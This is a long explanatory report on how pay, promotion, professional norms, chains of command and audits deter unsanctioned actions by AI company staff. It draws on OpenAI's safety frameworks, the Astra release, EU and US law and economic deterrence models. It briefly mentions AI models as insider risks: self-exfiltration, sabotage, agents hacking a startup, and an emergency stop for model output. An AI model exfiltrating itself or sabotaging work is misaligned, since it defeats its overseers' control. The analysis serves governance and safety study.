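# Career incentives, professional norms and chains of command as checks on unsanctioned action by AI company staff

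## What counts as unsanctioned action, and what is meant to prevent it

AI companies depend on staff who can alter a model, copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or start an expensive training run. Company rules reserve each of these decisions for particular people or committees. An action is unsanctioned when an employee takes it without their approval. Employers in every field try to prevent such actions, partly with locks and passwords and partly by influencing employees through pay, promotion, professional standards and a chain of command. Economists, psychologists and researchers who study banks, police forces and armies were examining those influences long before AI companies existed.

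A hypothetical engineer, Ruth, works on the team that runs a company's chat assistant. The assistant follows a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the company places before every conversation. Because Ruth is on call for outages, her account lets her edit the prompt and put a new version live within minutes. Under the company's rules, a policy lead decides what the assistant may say about medicines and must approve any change to this in writing. One evening, Ruth rewrites the instructions on medicines without asking anyone.

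Ruth had access, meaning that the company's systems let her make the change, but not authority, meaning that its rules did not entitle her to decide on it. Nuclear security specialists have long distinguished the two. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a 2020 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, treats access, authority and knowledge as separate attributes, any one of which gives an insider an advantage over an outsider. It gives the reverse of Ruth's case as an example, in which a headquarters manager who can barely enter the plant may still have the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order. Authority can also be limited by purpose. CU Times' *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* (2004) describes two credit union employees whose job was to update credit reports. In 1996 they began selling updates, which they were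 not entitled to do, at a cost of more than $215,000.

Employees tend to have more access than authority, even where nobody intends it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes "privilege creep", in which employees change roles and keep the access rights of the old one. In Ruth's case the company allowed this deliberately, because an on-call engineer must be able to edit the live system to repair it. Her edit is also small by the field's standards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting scheme for internally used models in which an update to a system prompt is a minor change, which does not by itself require a fresh risk assessment.

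### What the term covers

A decision is sanctioned if the person or body authorised by the organisation's rules makes it by the required procedure. The policy lead had the authority to approve Ruth's idea, but a nod in a corridor would not have sanctioned it, because the rules require written approval. An unsanctioned action is something a member of staff does, in or through their job, that the authorised decision-maker has not approved or has forbidden, whatever its motive or merit.

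Security work uses the related term "insider threat", which here means harm to an organisation by someone who misuses access it gave them. Official definitions are often wider. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Defining Insider Threats* includes harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects such definitions and points out that they require no malice and apply "even if the insider believes their actions are righteous or harmless". Martin and Mercer define an insider more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways.

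Neither usage quite matches unsanctioned action. An employee who clicks a disguised link and lets an attacker in is an unwitting insider, but she never decided to bypass anyone. Ruth's edit, by contrast, is unsanctioned even if it harms nobody and improves the assistant.

### Four motives

The edit would look the same in the log whatever Ruth's reasons were. She might have made it for private gain, because a drug company paid her or because a jump in usage figures would help her next pay review. The credit union employees also fall into this category. Revenge is a less clear fit because it may bring only satisfaction, but it is still a private end pursued against the employer's interests. How common revenge is depends on the sector. Greed was the leading motive in the financial cases that CU Times reported, whereas Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* lists revenge, usually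 after a bad event at work, as the most frequently reported motive in attacks on critical infrastructure.

Or Ruth took a well-meant shortcut. The assistant was refusing harmless questions about aspirin, and customers were complaining. The policy lead was asleep, but she felt sure, perhaps rightly, that he would agree.

A third Ruth acts from conscience. She believes that the approved instructions lead the assistant to recommend dangerous doses, she has said so, and her superiors have overruled her. Security guides usually classify such a motive as ideological, and Delaney and colleagues write of "misguided ideological motivations". But the employee and the company often disagree about whether a particular conviction is misguided.

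In the last version somebody outside the company has recruited or coerced her. Counterintelligence officers group the motives that recruiters exploit as money, ideology, coercion and ego. *All About MICE*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that most recruits have more than one of these motives, so this category overlaps with private gain and conscience. The US Defense Personnel Security Research Center, PERSEREC, found that among Americans caught spying since 1990, money had declined as a primary motive, while foreign ties had made divided loyalties a more likely one. Sometimes the insider makes the approach. According to a US defence training text, DISA's *Insider Threat*, 70% of the known American spies in one report had volunteered. Recruitment is a separate category because of the outsider's resources. A foreign intelligence service can pay the recruit,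 threaten her family and teach her how to hide, and Martin and Mercer place insiders directed by a capable outside power among the most dangerous.

The same deterrent works differently depending on the person's motive. Suppose the company threatens to dismiss anyone who edits the medicine instructions without approval. If Ruth wants money, she weighs what she would gain against what she would lose, and the threat gives her more to lose. If she is taking a shortcut, she makes no such comparison, because she doesn't think she is breaking a rule that anyone cares about. A clear rule and a policy lead who answers the phone at night would do more than a harsher penalty. If she acts from conscience, she may be willing to accept dismissal, and then the useful remedy is another way to get the danger looked at. If an outsider is paying her, he can make up the lost salary, and if he is blackmailing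 her, he can threaten something worse than unemployment.

### Four controls

Pay and dismissal are the most familiar control. They are career incentives, a term that covers any effect of present conduct on future pay, promotion, equity, reputation or employment. These incentives deter Ruth because she foresees that the company may find out about her edit, that she would then lose her job, and that the job is worth more to her than the edit. Her expected loss is larger if she has more deferred pay, meaning pay or equity that she earns now, receives later and can forfeit on dismissal. It is smaller if the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the act and traces it to her, is lower. Tracing matters as much as discovery because, in the IAEA's judgement, an insider who works by stealth might risk detection of the act but would probably stop if identification were likely. CISA's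 *Insider Threat Mitigation* also counts former employees as insiders. Career incentives do little to deter someone whom the company has already dismissed, or who expects dismissal next week, because that person has little left to lose.

Promotion prospects influence behaviour over a longer period, including conduct too minor to justify dismissal. If the people who decide on promotions notice how Ruth handles approvals, and she wants to lead the team, she has a reason to wait for the policy lead even when the penalty for not waiting is trivial. Promotion also determines, over the years, who holds the posts with the most authority, so a company that promotes careful people will have more of them in those posts. But managers who reward whoever ships fastest encourage shortcuts. Rewards may also raise morale and loyalty so that fewer people want to harm the organisation, which is why the IAEA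 recommends good working conditions and recognition.

A professional norm is a standard of conduct, written or unwritten, that members of an occupation hold each other to. Engineers, for example, might expect each other not to change a live system without a colleague's review. Ruth might follow this norm because she would be ashamed of the edit, or she might never seriously consider making it. Her colleagues can also enforce the norm by thinking less of her, refusing to help or reporting her. Ruth's own restraint doesn't depend on anyone detecting the edit, so norms may be valuable where monitoring is poor. But an occupation's standards may differ from what the employer wants. A norm that engineers protect the public would restrain Ruth if she were taking the drug company's money, but encourage her if she thought the approved doses were dangerous.

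The chain of command is the ordered set of people through whom authority to decide passes and to whom each person answers. It reduces unsanctioned action partly because Ruth knows whose decision this is and whom to wake, and partly because somebody has a duty to supervise her. A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve or take part before an act can proceed. Ruth then has to persuade or deceive a colleague, who may have reasons to refuse even if she has none. The rule fails when the second person signs without looking, or joins in. Written procedures also help, because the IAEA notes that they supply a baseline, so that other staff can spot a departure from routine and challenge it.

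These four controls affect whether Ruth wants to act and whether other people go along with her. A technical barrier, such as an access permission she lacks, stops her whatever she wants, at least until she finds a way round it. Delaney and colleagues make a similar distinction when they sort the risk into means, motive and opportunity, with vetting and deterrence under motive and access limits and monitoring under opportunity.

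In practice the two kinds of measure depend on each other. A log of every edit is a technical measure, but much of its value against Ruth comes from making detection more likely, which gives the threat of dismissal some force. The IAEA lists the two-person rule among administrative measures, beside procedures and sanctions, but the rule is also a barrier if the software blocks an edit until a second account approves it. Barriers also weaken as working habits change. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, CISA's revised guidance of September 2026 covers how hybrid and remote work alter an organisation's control over access.

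### Unsanctioned, wrongful, harmful

An unsanctioned act is one that the rules don't authorize, and it may or may not be justified. If the approved instructions really were recommending dangerous doses, Ruth's edit might prevent deaths, and people could reasonably disagree about whether she did wrong. The law sometimes protects employees who act without their employer's approval. A protected disclosure, for example, is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation, even if the employer did not approve it. But this protection covers reporting and would not obviously cover rewriting the prompt.

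An authorised order can still be dangerous. The IAEA notes that an insider can hold any position "from the highest level to the lowest", and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) allows that company executives may be tempted to subvert AI systems. Suppose that the chief executive orders Ruth, through every proper channel, to make the assistant quietly favour his own investments. Staff trained to act only with approval, and never to refuse an approved order, would carry this out promptly. Controls that strengthen obedience therefore reduce the risk of staff acting without approval, but may increase the risk of executives misusing AI systems, depending on who the executives are and who can check them.

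These controls apply to people rather than AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the insider risk from AI models with privileged access is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff. This has some force for the damage an insider can do, since a leaked file does the same harm whoever leaks it, but it does not hold for the remedies. Martin and Mercer observe that people can face legal penalties, while it is unclear whether an AI system could be accountable in any meaningful sense, and that human wellbeing depends on social relationships in a way that does not apply to current AI systems. An AI agent has no salary to lose and no colleagues whose good opinion it needs to keep. Delaney and colleagues likewise assess misbehaving models and disloyal staff as separate threats. As companies hand staff work to AI agents, the amount that controls on people can achieve changes.

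### The acts that nobody counts

Evidence on the four controls comes from company rules and statutes, economic models, experiments, statistical studies of civil servants, financial advisers and police officers, and case histories from armed forces and banks. AI companies supply little beyond their own policies and a few incidents, some only alleged. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions one alleged incident, in which an intern sabotaged a model's training. Most conclusions about Ruth's employer are therefore inferences from other workplaces.

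Nearly all of this evidence leaves out acts that were never detected, and even the known cases are few. Berkman Klein Center's *Insider Threat Study* summarises a banking study of 23 incidents by 26 insiders, and warns that companies probably under-report insider attacks because they fear publicity and liability. Martin and Mercer point out that the most skilled insiders may never be detected, so organisations wrongly treat a lack of evidence as a sign that no attacks have occurred. Similarly, the finding that 70% of American spies volunteered covers only spies who were caught, and recruits with professional handlers may well be harder to catch.

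Missing cases can also hide whether a control works. If a company's staff commit 100 unsanctioned acts a year and managers discover one in ten, the managers see ten. If heavier penalties and better logs then cut the number of acts to 50 and raise the discovery rate to one in five, the managers still see ten and might conclude that the reform achieved nothing. A collection of known cases is also likely to include too many people who leaked documents to the press out of conscience, who usually want publicity, and too few recruited spies, who want secrecy.

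Researchers can avoid part of the problem by creating the events themselves. For *Economic Espionage*, a study by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, investigators sent employees three increasingly explicit recruitment messages, modelled on ones that foreign adversaries had used. Because they knew who had received the messages, they could calculate the share of people who reported them, which was no more than 39%. This figure measures willingness to report an approach, not willingness to accept one, but it suggests how much a security department would miss if it relied on employees coming forward.

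## Who may decide what in AI companies, according to their rules and the law

Ruth's edit was unsanctioned because her company had given the decision to somebody else. Few companies publish rules as detailed as her company's, but the largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they test new models for dangerous abilities and who acts on the results. Regulators in California, New York and the European Union now expect such documents.

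### How OpenAI divides the decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical work that could help someone make a weapon, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of threat. Both need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

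At OpenAI, staff first run automated tests on a model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several departments, reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could still occur and how well the protections work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose tighter conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

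OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". So if the chief executive releases a model against the group's advice, the release is sanctioned, and an engineer who blocks it on her own initiative is taking unsanctioned action. Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and it must hear of the disagreement in time to do so. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. This makes it harder for leadership to overrule the group unnoticed.

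| Decision at OpenAI | Who prepares or proposes it | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule or oversee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the framework covers a doubtful case | Staff working on the model | – | Safety Advisory Group | Board |
| Release, or significant internal use, of a covered model | Staff who test it and plan safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designate | Board |
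| Access to unreleased model weights | The person who wants access | – | More than one approver | – |
| Changes to the Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group, executives, or senior safety, security, compliance and legal officers | Other internal teams | Legal department runs the process | Board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board, for material changes |

The last two rows come from the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how its practices match Californian and European rules. It assigns legal responsibility for compliance in California to OpenAI OpCo LLC and in the EU to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose own directors oversee the risk there. Under this framework, a risk is systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of losses, in a single incident. That threshold is far below the level of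 harm in the older *Preparedness Framework*.

This procedure mostly doesn't cover ordinary training runs. The *Preparedness Framework* is mainly about deployment, and OpenAI applies it to a model still in training only if forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A researcher who wants to start a routine run must therefore follow the company's unpublished rules on computing budgets and project approval, and an outsider can't tell from the framework whether she has broken them.

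Job titles can also change before the documents that name them are updated. The Head of Preparedness is one of the officers who may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and moved senior members elsewhere. OpenAI denied this to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), saying that its research leads for the three risk areas all reported to the head of safety. Whichever account is right, an employee with a worrying test result needs to know who currently holds the post.

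Other developers have divided the decision differently. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board before going ahead. This resembles a two-person rule, although its value depends on how freely the officer can disagree with the chief executive. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 required internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, to approve its response plans, and Meta's framework of the same month assigned approval to a leadership team. None of these arrangements gave the researchers who built a model the authority to release it.

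### Astra, from first tests to release

OpenAI took a model called Astra through its procedure in August and September 2026, and at each stage somebody could have acted without approval.

The first step is to decide whether a model needs assessment. Astra clearly did, because the framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. The answer is less clear for copies and updates. OpenAI does not ordinarily require more safety measures for a model that staff have fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) from one that fell below the High threshold, unless there is reason to think its abilities have jumped. If a researcher noticed such a jump and told no one, the question would not reach the Safety Advisory Group.

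Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on preliminary test results, OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattack. The people who run such tests have considerable influence over what their superiors believe. An evaluator who left out an awkward result, or who stopped trying to draw out a dangerous ability after early attempts failed, could lead the chief executive to make a properly authorised decision based on false information. Checking logs for unauthorised releases would not detect this, because the release would have been authorised.

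OpenAI responded by pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By mid-August it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to prepare models for release, and was holding back its largest planned run of this kind, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president, as saying that staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the runs met the new requirements. A pause like this tempts people to take well-meant shortcuts. For example, a researcher who is sure that a paused project is harmless might run it under another project's name.

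OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a company post of November 2026. The control is part of the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on each team to build its own off switch. It would stop a disguised run only after somebody noticed the disguise.

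On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was then to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for the Critical level. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, and by August it was rewriting the document. Changes go through the usual procedure, in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive decides. The chief executive was therefore bound by the rule but could also revise it, subject to the board. AFP reported that Astra's rollout to selected customers began on 3 September.

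For High models, the framework calls for strict limits on access and multi-person approval of changes to critical infrastructure. If the release system counts as critical and the software enforces the approvals, an engineer who wanted to release Astra early would have needed a colleague to approve the change, either knowingly or through carelessness. But she could have released it alone with her password if the approval is only a custom.

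Many staff can use a model well before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not oblige it to consult the group. During internal deployment, IT之家 reports, employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. An employee who connects the model to a system that nobody approved has taken an unsanctioned action without changing the model or releasing anything. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools, so this may be easier to detect than a missing test result.

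After release, the framework requires a new review of any significant change in how people can use the model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. But published frameworks cover catastrophic risk, and most of the unsanctioned actions staff could take in an ordinary week, such as Ruth's edit, fall under internal rules that outsiders never see.

### What the law asks of internal organisation

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, sets out one way to comply. Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to define who is responsible for overseeing systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance, meaning an evidence-backed judgement that the controls are adequate. METR (2025), a non-profit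 that tests AI models, prepared a template framework linked to the Code. Its section on risk responsibility also includes headings for allocating appropriate resources and promoting "a healthy risk culture".

Under the Code, that culture includes staff incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and enough independence for those who assess the risk. Apart from the bans on retaliation against employees who report danger, this provision is the closest that European, Californian or New York rules for AI developers come to regulating career incentives. It is so vague that a company could point to a line in its performance review form, and a regulator would have trouble showing that managers ignored it. The Code is more concrete on insider threats. As Delaney and colleagues note, it requires protection against them and extends the term to models that copy themselves out of the company or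 commit sabotage.

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its own procedures. It must also explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", which includes the company's own staff. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially the same text.

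Both laws cover models that a company uses only internally. The developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and must review whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. Whether an employee's unsanctioned act puts the company in breach of the law can therefore depend on how the company worded its own framework. If the framework promises that two people will approve every transfer of weights, an employee who skips the second approval may put the company in breach, even if the transfer does no harm. If it promises only "appropriate" controls, the same act may breach only an internal rule. A stricter framework thus carries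 more legal risk, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer loose wording.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It might still affect the chain of command, because a worried employee could go to the auditor or the board committee, neither of which reports to the chief executive. Its effect depends on whom each company chooses for these roles and what it lets them see.

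### Checking whether anyone follows the rules

A published framework is good evidence that a company had a rule on a certain date, but poor evidence that staff followed it under deadline pressure before a launch. It provides almost no evidence about whether employees who waited for approval were later promoted over those who did not. Answering these questions requires records and witnesses from inside the company.

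*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that internal auditors examine an AI company's controls and report directly to its board, as they have long done in banks and listed companies. The paper sorts the information auditors might use by what it can prove. Organisation charts and policies show what a company intends, and written procedures show whether it has designed a control sensibly. To learn whether the control works, auditors need interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, and for some questions technical logs. An auditor interested in career incentives would also want promotion decisions and performance reviews.

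Audits could examine the model, the systems around it, or governance. Governance audits test whether the right people made the decisions and whether anyone could bypass a release gate. They are the cheapest kind, and their findings stay valid longest because reporting lines change more slowly than models. But they can miss serious failures to act on a policy. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet nobody patched a known vulnerability that attackers then used. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour combining the three kinds. For an AI company, this would mean reading the rule on weight access and then checking the logs to see who had copied weights and who had approved it.

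Companies usually audit their high-risk areas only once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company might make three release decisions between audits. They suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after a serious event, such as a deployment decision made without the required safety sign-off. More frequent audits would catch more, but would also take safety staff away from their work for interviews and paperwork.

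Career incentives can affect auditors too. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to be separate from product and safety teams, and insulated from incentives tied to building or releasing models. A company that recruits auditors from its technical staff gains expertise, but they may end up reviewing controls they helped design. Outside firms look more independent, but some also hope to sell the company consulting services, and giving outsiders access to model weights increases the number of people who could leak them. Gomez and colleagues consider the most flexible arrangement to be a permanent chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. This seems sensible for AI developers, provided the board, not the chief executive, decides the chief auditor's pay and dismissal.

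OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside organisations that will work on site: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their first task is to assess the models and the safeguards around them, so they will learn about staff conduct mostly in passing. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September, even if it plausibly satisfies the White House accord. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This condition protects secrets and guards against gossip, but employees are also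 the people most likely to tell an outsider that a rule is not followed in practice.

Delaney and colleagues instead ask companies to report on insider threats directly to regulators, in a confidential annex, since a detailed account of the defences would help a malicious insider. Under "means", a company would report how much its internal models could help an employee build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, compared with models that anyone can use. Under "opportunity", it would count the staff at each level of access, including those who can use versions without safety filters. It would also describe its logging, its multi-party approvals and its tests of what an insider working with a foreign intelligence service could achieve. Such tests matter because Anthropic said in a risk report of February 2026 that its security standard at the time was not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders".

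The motive indicators are the most relevant to career incentives and professional norms, but they are the least developed. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to report a summary of background checks, every known case of staff disregarding security rules (with or without harmful intent), and the number of people they flagged as a concern. The paper mentions deterrence but lists no measure of it, such as how often staff lost a bonus or promotion over a violation. It also treats a low number of flagged employees as reassuring, though that number depends on how hard the company looks. A regulator could interpret the number better if companies also reported how many access records they checked to find those cases and what happened to the people involved.

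## Economic models of pay, promotion and dismissal

Economists can measure deterrence by how much a person would lose if dismissed. This measure grew out of work on corruption. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how a government can stop police officers, auditors and other enforcers from taking bribes. They proposed paying these officials more than they could earn elsewhere, so that anyone who lost the job would also lose the extra pay.

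### The deterrence condition

Suppose that an unsanctioned act would bring an employee a gain G, which she keeps even if the company catches her. Let p be the detection probability and L the total cost to her of dismissal. Her expected loss is p × L, and if she cares only about money, she refrains when

p × L ≥ G.

The following figures are invented. Ruth earns $0.9 million a year. If her company dismissed her, she could earn $0.8 million elsewhere, and she expects the difference to last three years, so she would lose $0.3 million in pay. She would also forfeit $1 million of unvested equity (shares the company has promised her but not yet handed over). Her total loss from dismissal, L, is therefore $1.3 million. If the company has a one-in-five chance of catching her, her expected loss is $0.26 million, so a drug company's offer of $0.1 million isn't worth taking.

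If a rival AI company would hire her and replace the lost equity, L falls to $0.3 million and the expected loss to $0.06 million. The same offer becomes profitable, although her employer has changed neither her pay nor its monitoring. To deter her by monitoring alone, her employer would need to catch her one time in three, compared with one time in thirteen when the equity was at stake.

In Becker and Stigler's model, as Olken presents it in *Corruption Lecture* (2017), an official who is caught loses the bribe as well as the job. The condition becomes p × L ≥ (1 − p) × G, which is easier to satisfy. In Ruth's case, L would have to be $0.4 million rather than $0.5 million. Which version applies depends on whether the company can take back the gain. It can cancel a bonus that Ruth earned by inflating usage figures, but it can't take back the satisfaction of revenge.

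The detection probability may also depend on what colleagues do. Olken's lecture includes a toy model in which p equals 1 minus the share of officials who are corrupt. If L is $0.3 million and the bribe is $0.1 million, an official does better by staying honest unless more than three-quarters of the others are corrupt. The same organisation could therefore settle into being mostly honest or mostly corrupt, and a temporary crackdown could have a permanent effect. The formula is arbitrary, but the mechanism is plausible for approvals. If Ruth makes an edit without written approval, it stands out in the log when everyone else on her team gets approval, but looks normal when half the team skips it.

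### Dismissal and the next job

The cost of dismissal depends heavily on the labour market, which is the subject of Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. They model ordinary shirking, so applying their results to unsanctioned edits is an extension, but the reasoning is the same. A worker either makes an effort that costs her e or makes none. The firm detects shirkers at a rate q and dismisses them. She works if

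q × (value of having the job − value of being unemployed) ≥ e.

The difference in brackets is L, and the effort she saves is G. If she could immediately get an equally good job, L would be zero and detection would not deter her.

A single firm can fix this by paying above the going rate. But other firms have the same reason to raise wages, and once they all have, a dismissed worker finds the same high wage elsewhere. In the model, unemployment restores the penalty. Higher wages reduce the number of workers that firms want to hire, so a dismissed worker has to wait for her next job. Shapiro and Stiglitz derive the lowest wage that prevents shirking:

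w = e + benefits + (e/q) × (b/u + r),

where b is the rate at which workers leave for unrelated reasons, u is the unemployment rate and r is the rate at which workers discount the future. To take invented numbers, let effort be worth $50,000 a year to the worker, let the firm catch a shirker once every two years on average, and let b be 10%, r 5% and benefits zero. At 5% unemployment, the firm must pay $255,000. At 2.5%, it must pay $455,000, and as unemployment approaches zero the required wage grows without limit.

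A pay rise across the whole AI industry would therefore add little to L, which depends on how much more Ruth earns than rivals would pay her and how long she would be out of work. Even if a rival would replace her equity, three months without her $0.8 million salary would cost her another $0.2 million. That raises L to $0.5 million and the expected loss to $0.1 million, equal to the drug company's offer.

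The model also implies that people who expect to leave anyway, such as an engineer who has already accepted another offer, are harder to deter. It gives firms a reason to pay more where misconduct does more damage or is harder to detect. By this logic, an AI company might pay staff who can copy model weights more than equally skilled colleagues who can't.

Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are identical, so dismissal carries no stigma. They acknowledge that a worker's concern for her reputation could discipline her even with full employment. If every AI company would refuse to hire someone who had sold access, L could be far larger than $1.3 million. But the next employer would have to find out about the sale, and a company that fears publicity may prefer to dismiss the worker quietly.

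Higher pay might also reduce misconduct without any threat of losing it. Rasmusen (1992) contrasts the usual explanation, that a good wage is a bond the worker can lose, with "satiation", in which a better-paid worker finds extra money less tempting. Satiation lowers G instead of raising L. If satiation is the main reason higher pay helps, a generous salary protects the company even if detection is poor or a rival offers to match the salary.

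### Deferred pay

Deferred pay increases L without necessarily increasing what the employee earns over her career. An extreme form is an entrance fee. As Olken explains, Becker and Stigler suggested that the government sell the job for (1 − p)/p times the bribe, where p is the probability of catching an offender, and repay the official through an above-market wage. For a bribe of $0.1 million, the fee is $0.4 million if the government catches one offender in five, and $9.9 million if it catches one in a hundred. Audits cost money and fees don't, so the cheapest policy seems to be enormous fees and almost no audits. But a government holding such a fee would profit by dismissing honest officials and selling their jobs again.

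Shapiro and Stiglitz make the same objection to wages that rise with seniority. A worker who accepts low pay now for high pay later has in effect left a deposit with the firm, and the firm can keep it by dismissing her just before the high pay begins. A firm that did this would get a bad reputation, but job applicants can't easily tell fair dismissals from unfair ones. Unvested equity has this weakness too. Ruth's company could save $1 million by finding a reason to dismiss her shortly before her shares vest.

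*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) argues that giving the forfeited money to a third party doesn't solve the problem. An employer that must give the money to charity can still threaten to declare a worker guilty unless she works harder or accepts lower pay. By the same reasoning, a manager could threaten Ruth with the loss of her equity to stop her from complaining about him.

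Dickens and colleagues ask why firms monitor workers so much when theory predicts that they should monitor very little and impose huge penalties. About 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and firms typically looked at every expense claim instead of checking a few and punishing cheats severely. Workers' lack of cash can't fully explain this, because firms could at least require new recruits to put up what cash they have. Dickens and colleagues also doubt that fear of dishonest employers is the main constraint at a typical firm. They think the most plausible explanations are legal limits on penalty clauses in contracts and the damage harsh penalties do to morale. If they are right, an AI company can't cut spending on logs and reviewers simply by putting more equity at stake.

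Severe penalties for small offences have another disadvantage, which Dickens and colleagues trace to Stigler. If the punishment for stealing $10 is as bad as the punishment for stealing $10,000, the thief may as well take the larger sum. They reply that a firm could take a larger share of the worker's bond for a worse offence. But a company can't vary the punishment this way if its only penalty is dismissal with loss of all unvested shares. Once Ruth has made one edit that could lose her the job and the shares, a second edit raises her chance of being caught but doesn't increase the penalty.

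Akerlof and Katz point out that if workers post no bond when they join, a wage that rises with seniority deters too little early in the contract, because new workers have not yet built up much to lose. In several stylised cases, it is cheaper for the firm to pay a premium throughout. With a large grant of shares on joining, workers instead have the most to lose at the start and less after each vesting date. If the $0.3 million pay difference stayed the same and the company granted her no more shares, Ruth would stop being deterred from taking the $0.1 million offer once more than four-fifths of her $1 million had vested.

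### Reputation and promotion

An employee has reason to care about other people's opinion of her ability, because much of what she stands to gain or lose depends on it. Economists call this motive career concerns, and Bengt Holmström set out the standard model in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). Employers don't know her ability, so they judge it from her results, which also depend on effort and luck. They expect her to work hard and allow for it, so her effort doesn't fool them. She has to work hard anyway, because if she did less, they would take her worse results as a sign of low ability. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu 2018) corrects some of the mathematics without changing the qualitative results.

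Early results have the most influence on employers' estimates of a worker's ability. Suppose that ability is fixed and that employers' initial uncertainty about it equals the noise in each result. The first result then moves their estimate halfway towards the ability it suggests, while the tenth moves it one-eleventh of the way. Career concerns are therefore strongest among junior staff, who would have the least to lose under a seniority scheme.

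This may not help the employer. Holmström argues that the employee cares about the return on her own human capital, the firm cares about its financial return, and the two may be only weakly related. If Ruth's future employers see the features she launched but not the approvals she waited for, she can improve her reputation by launching without waiting. A researcher might publish a finding that the company wanted to keep secret, because she would get the credit while the company bore the loss. An evaluator who fears that a disappointing result will look like her own failure has a reason to leave it out of her report.

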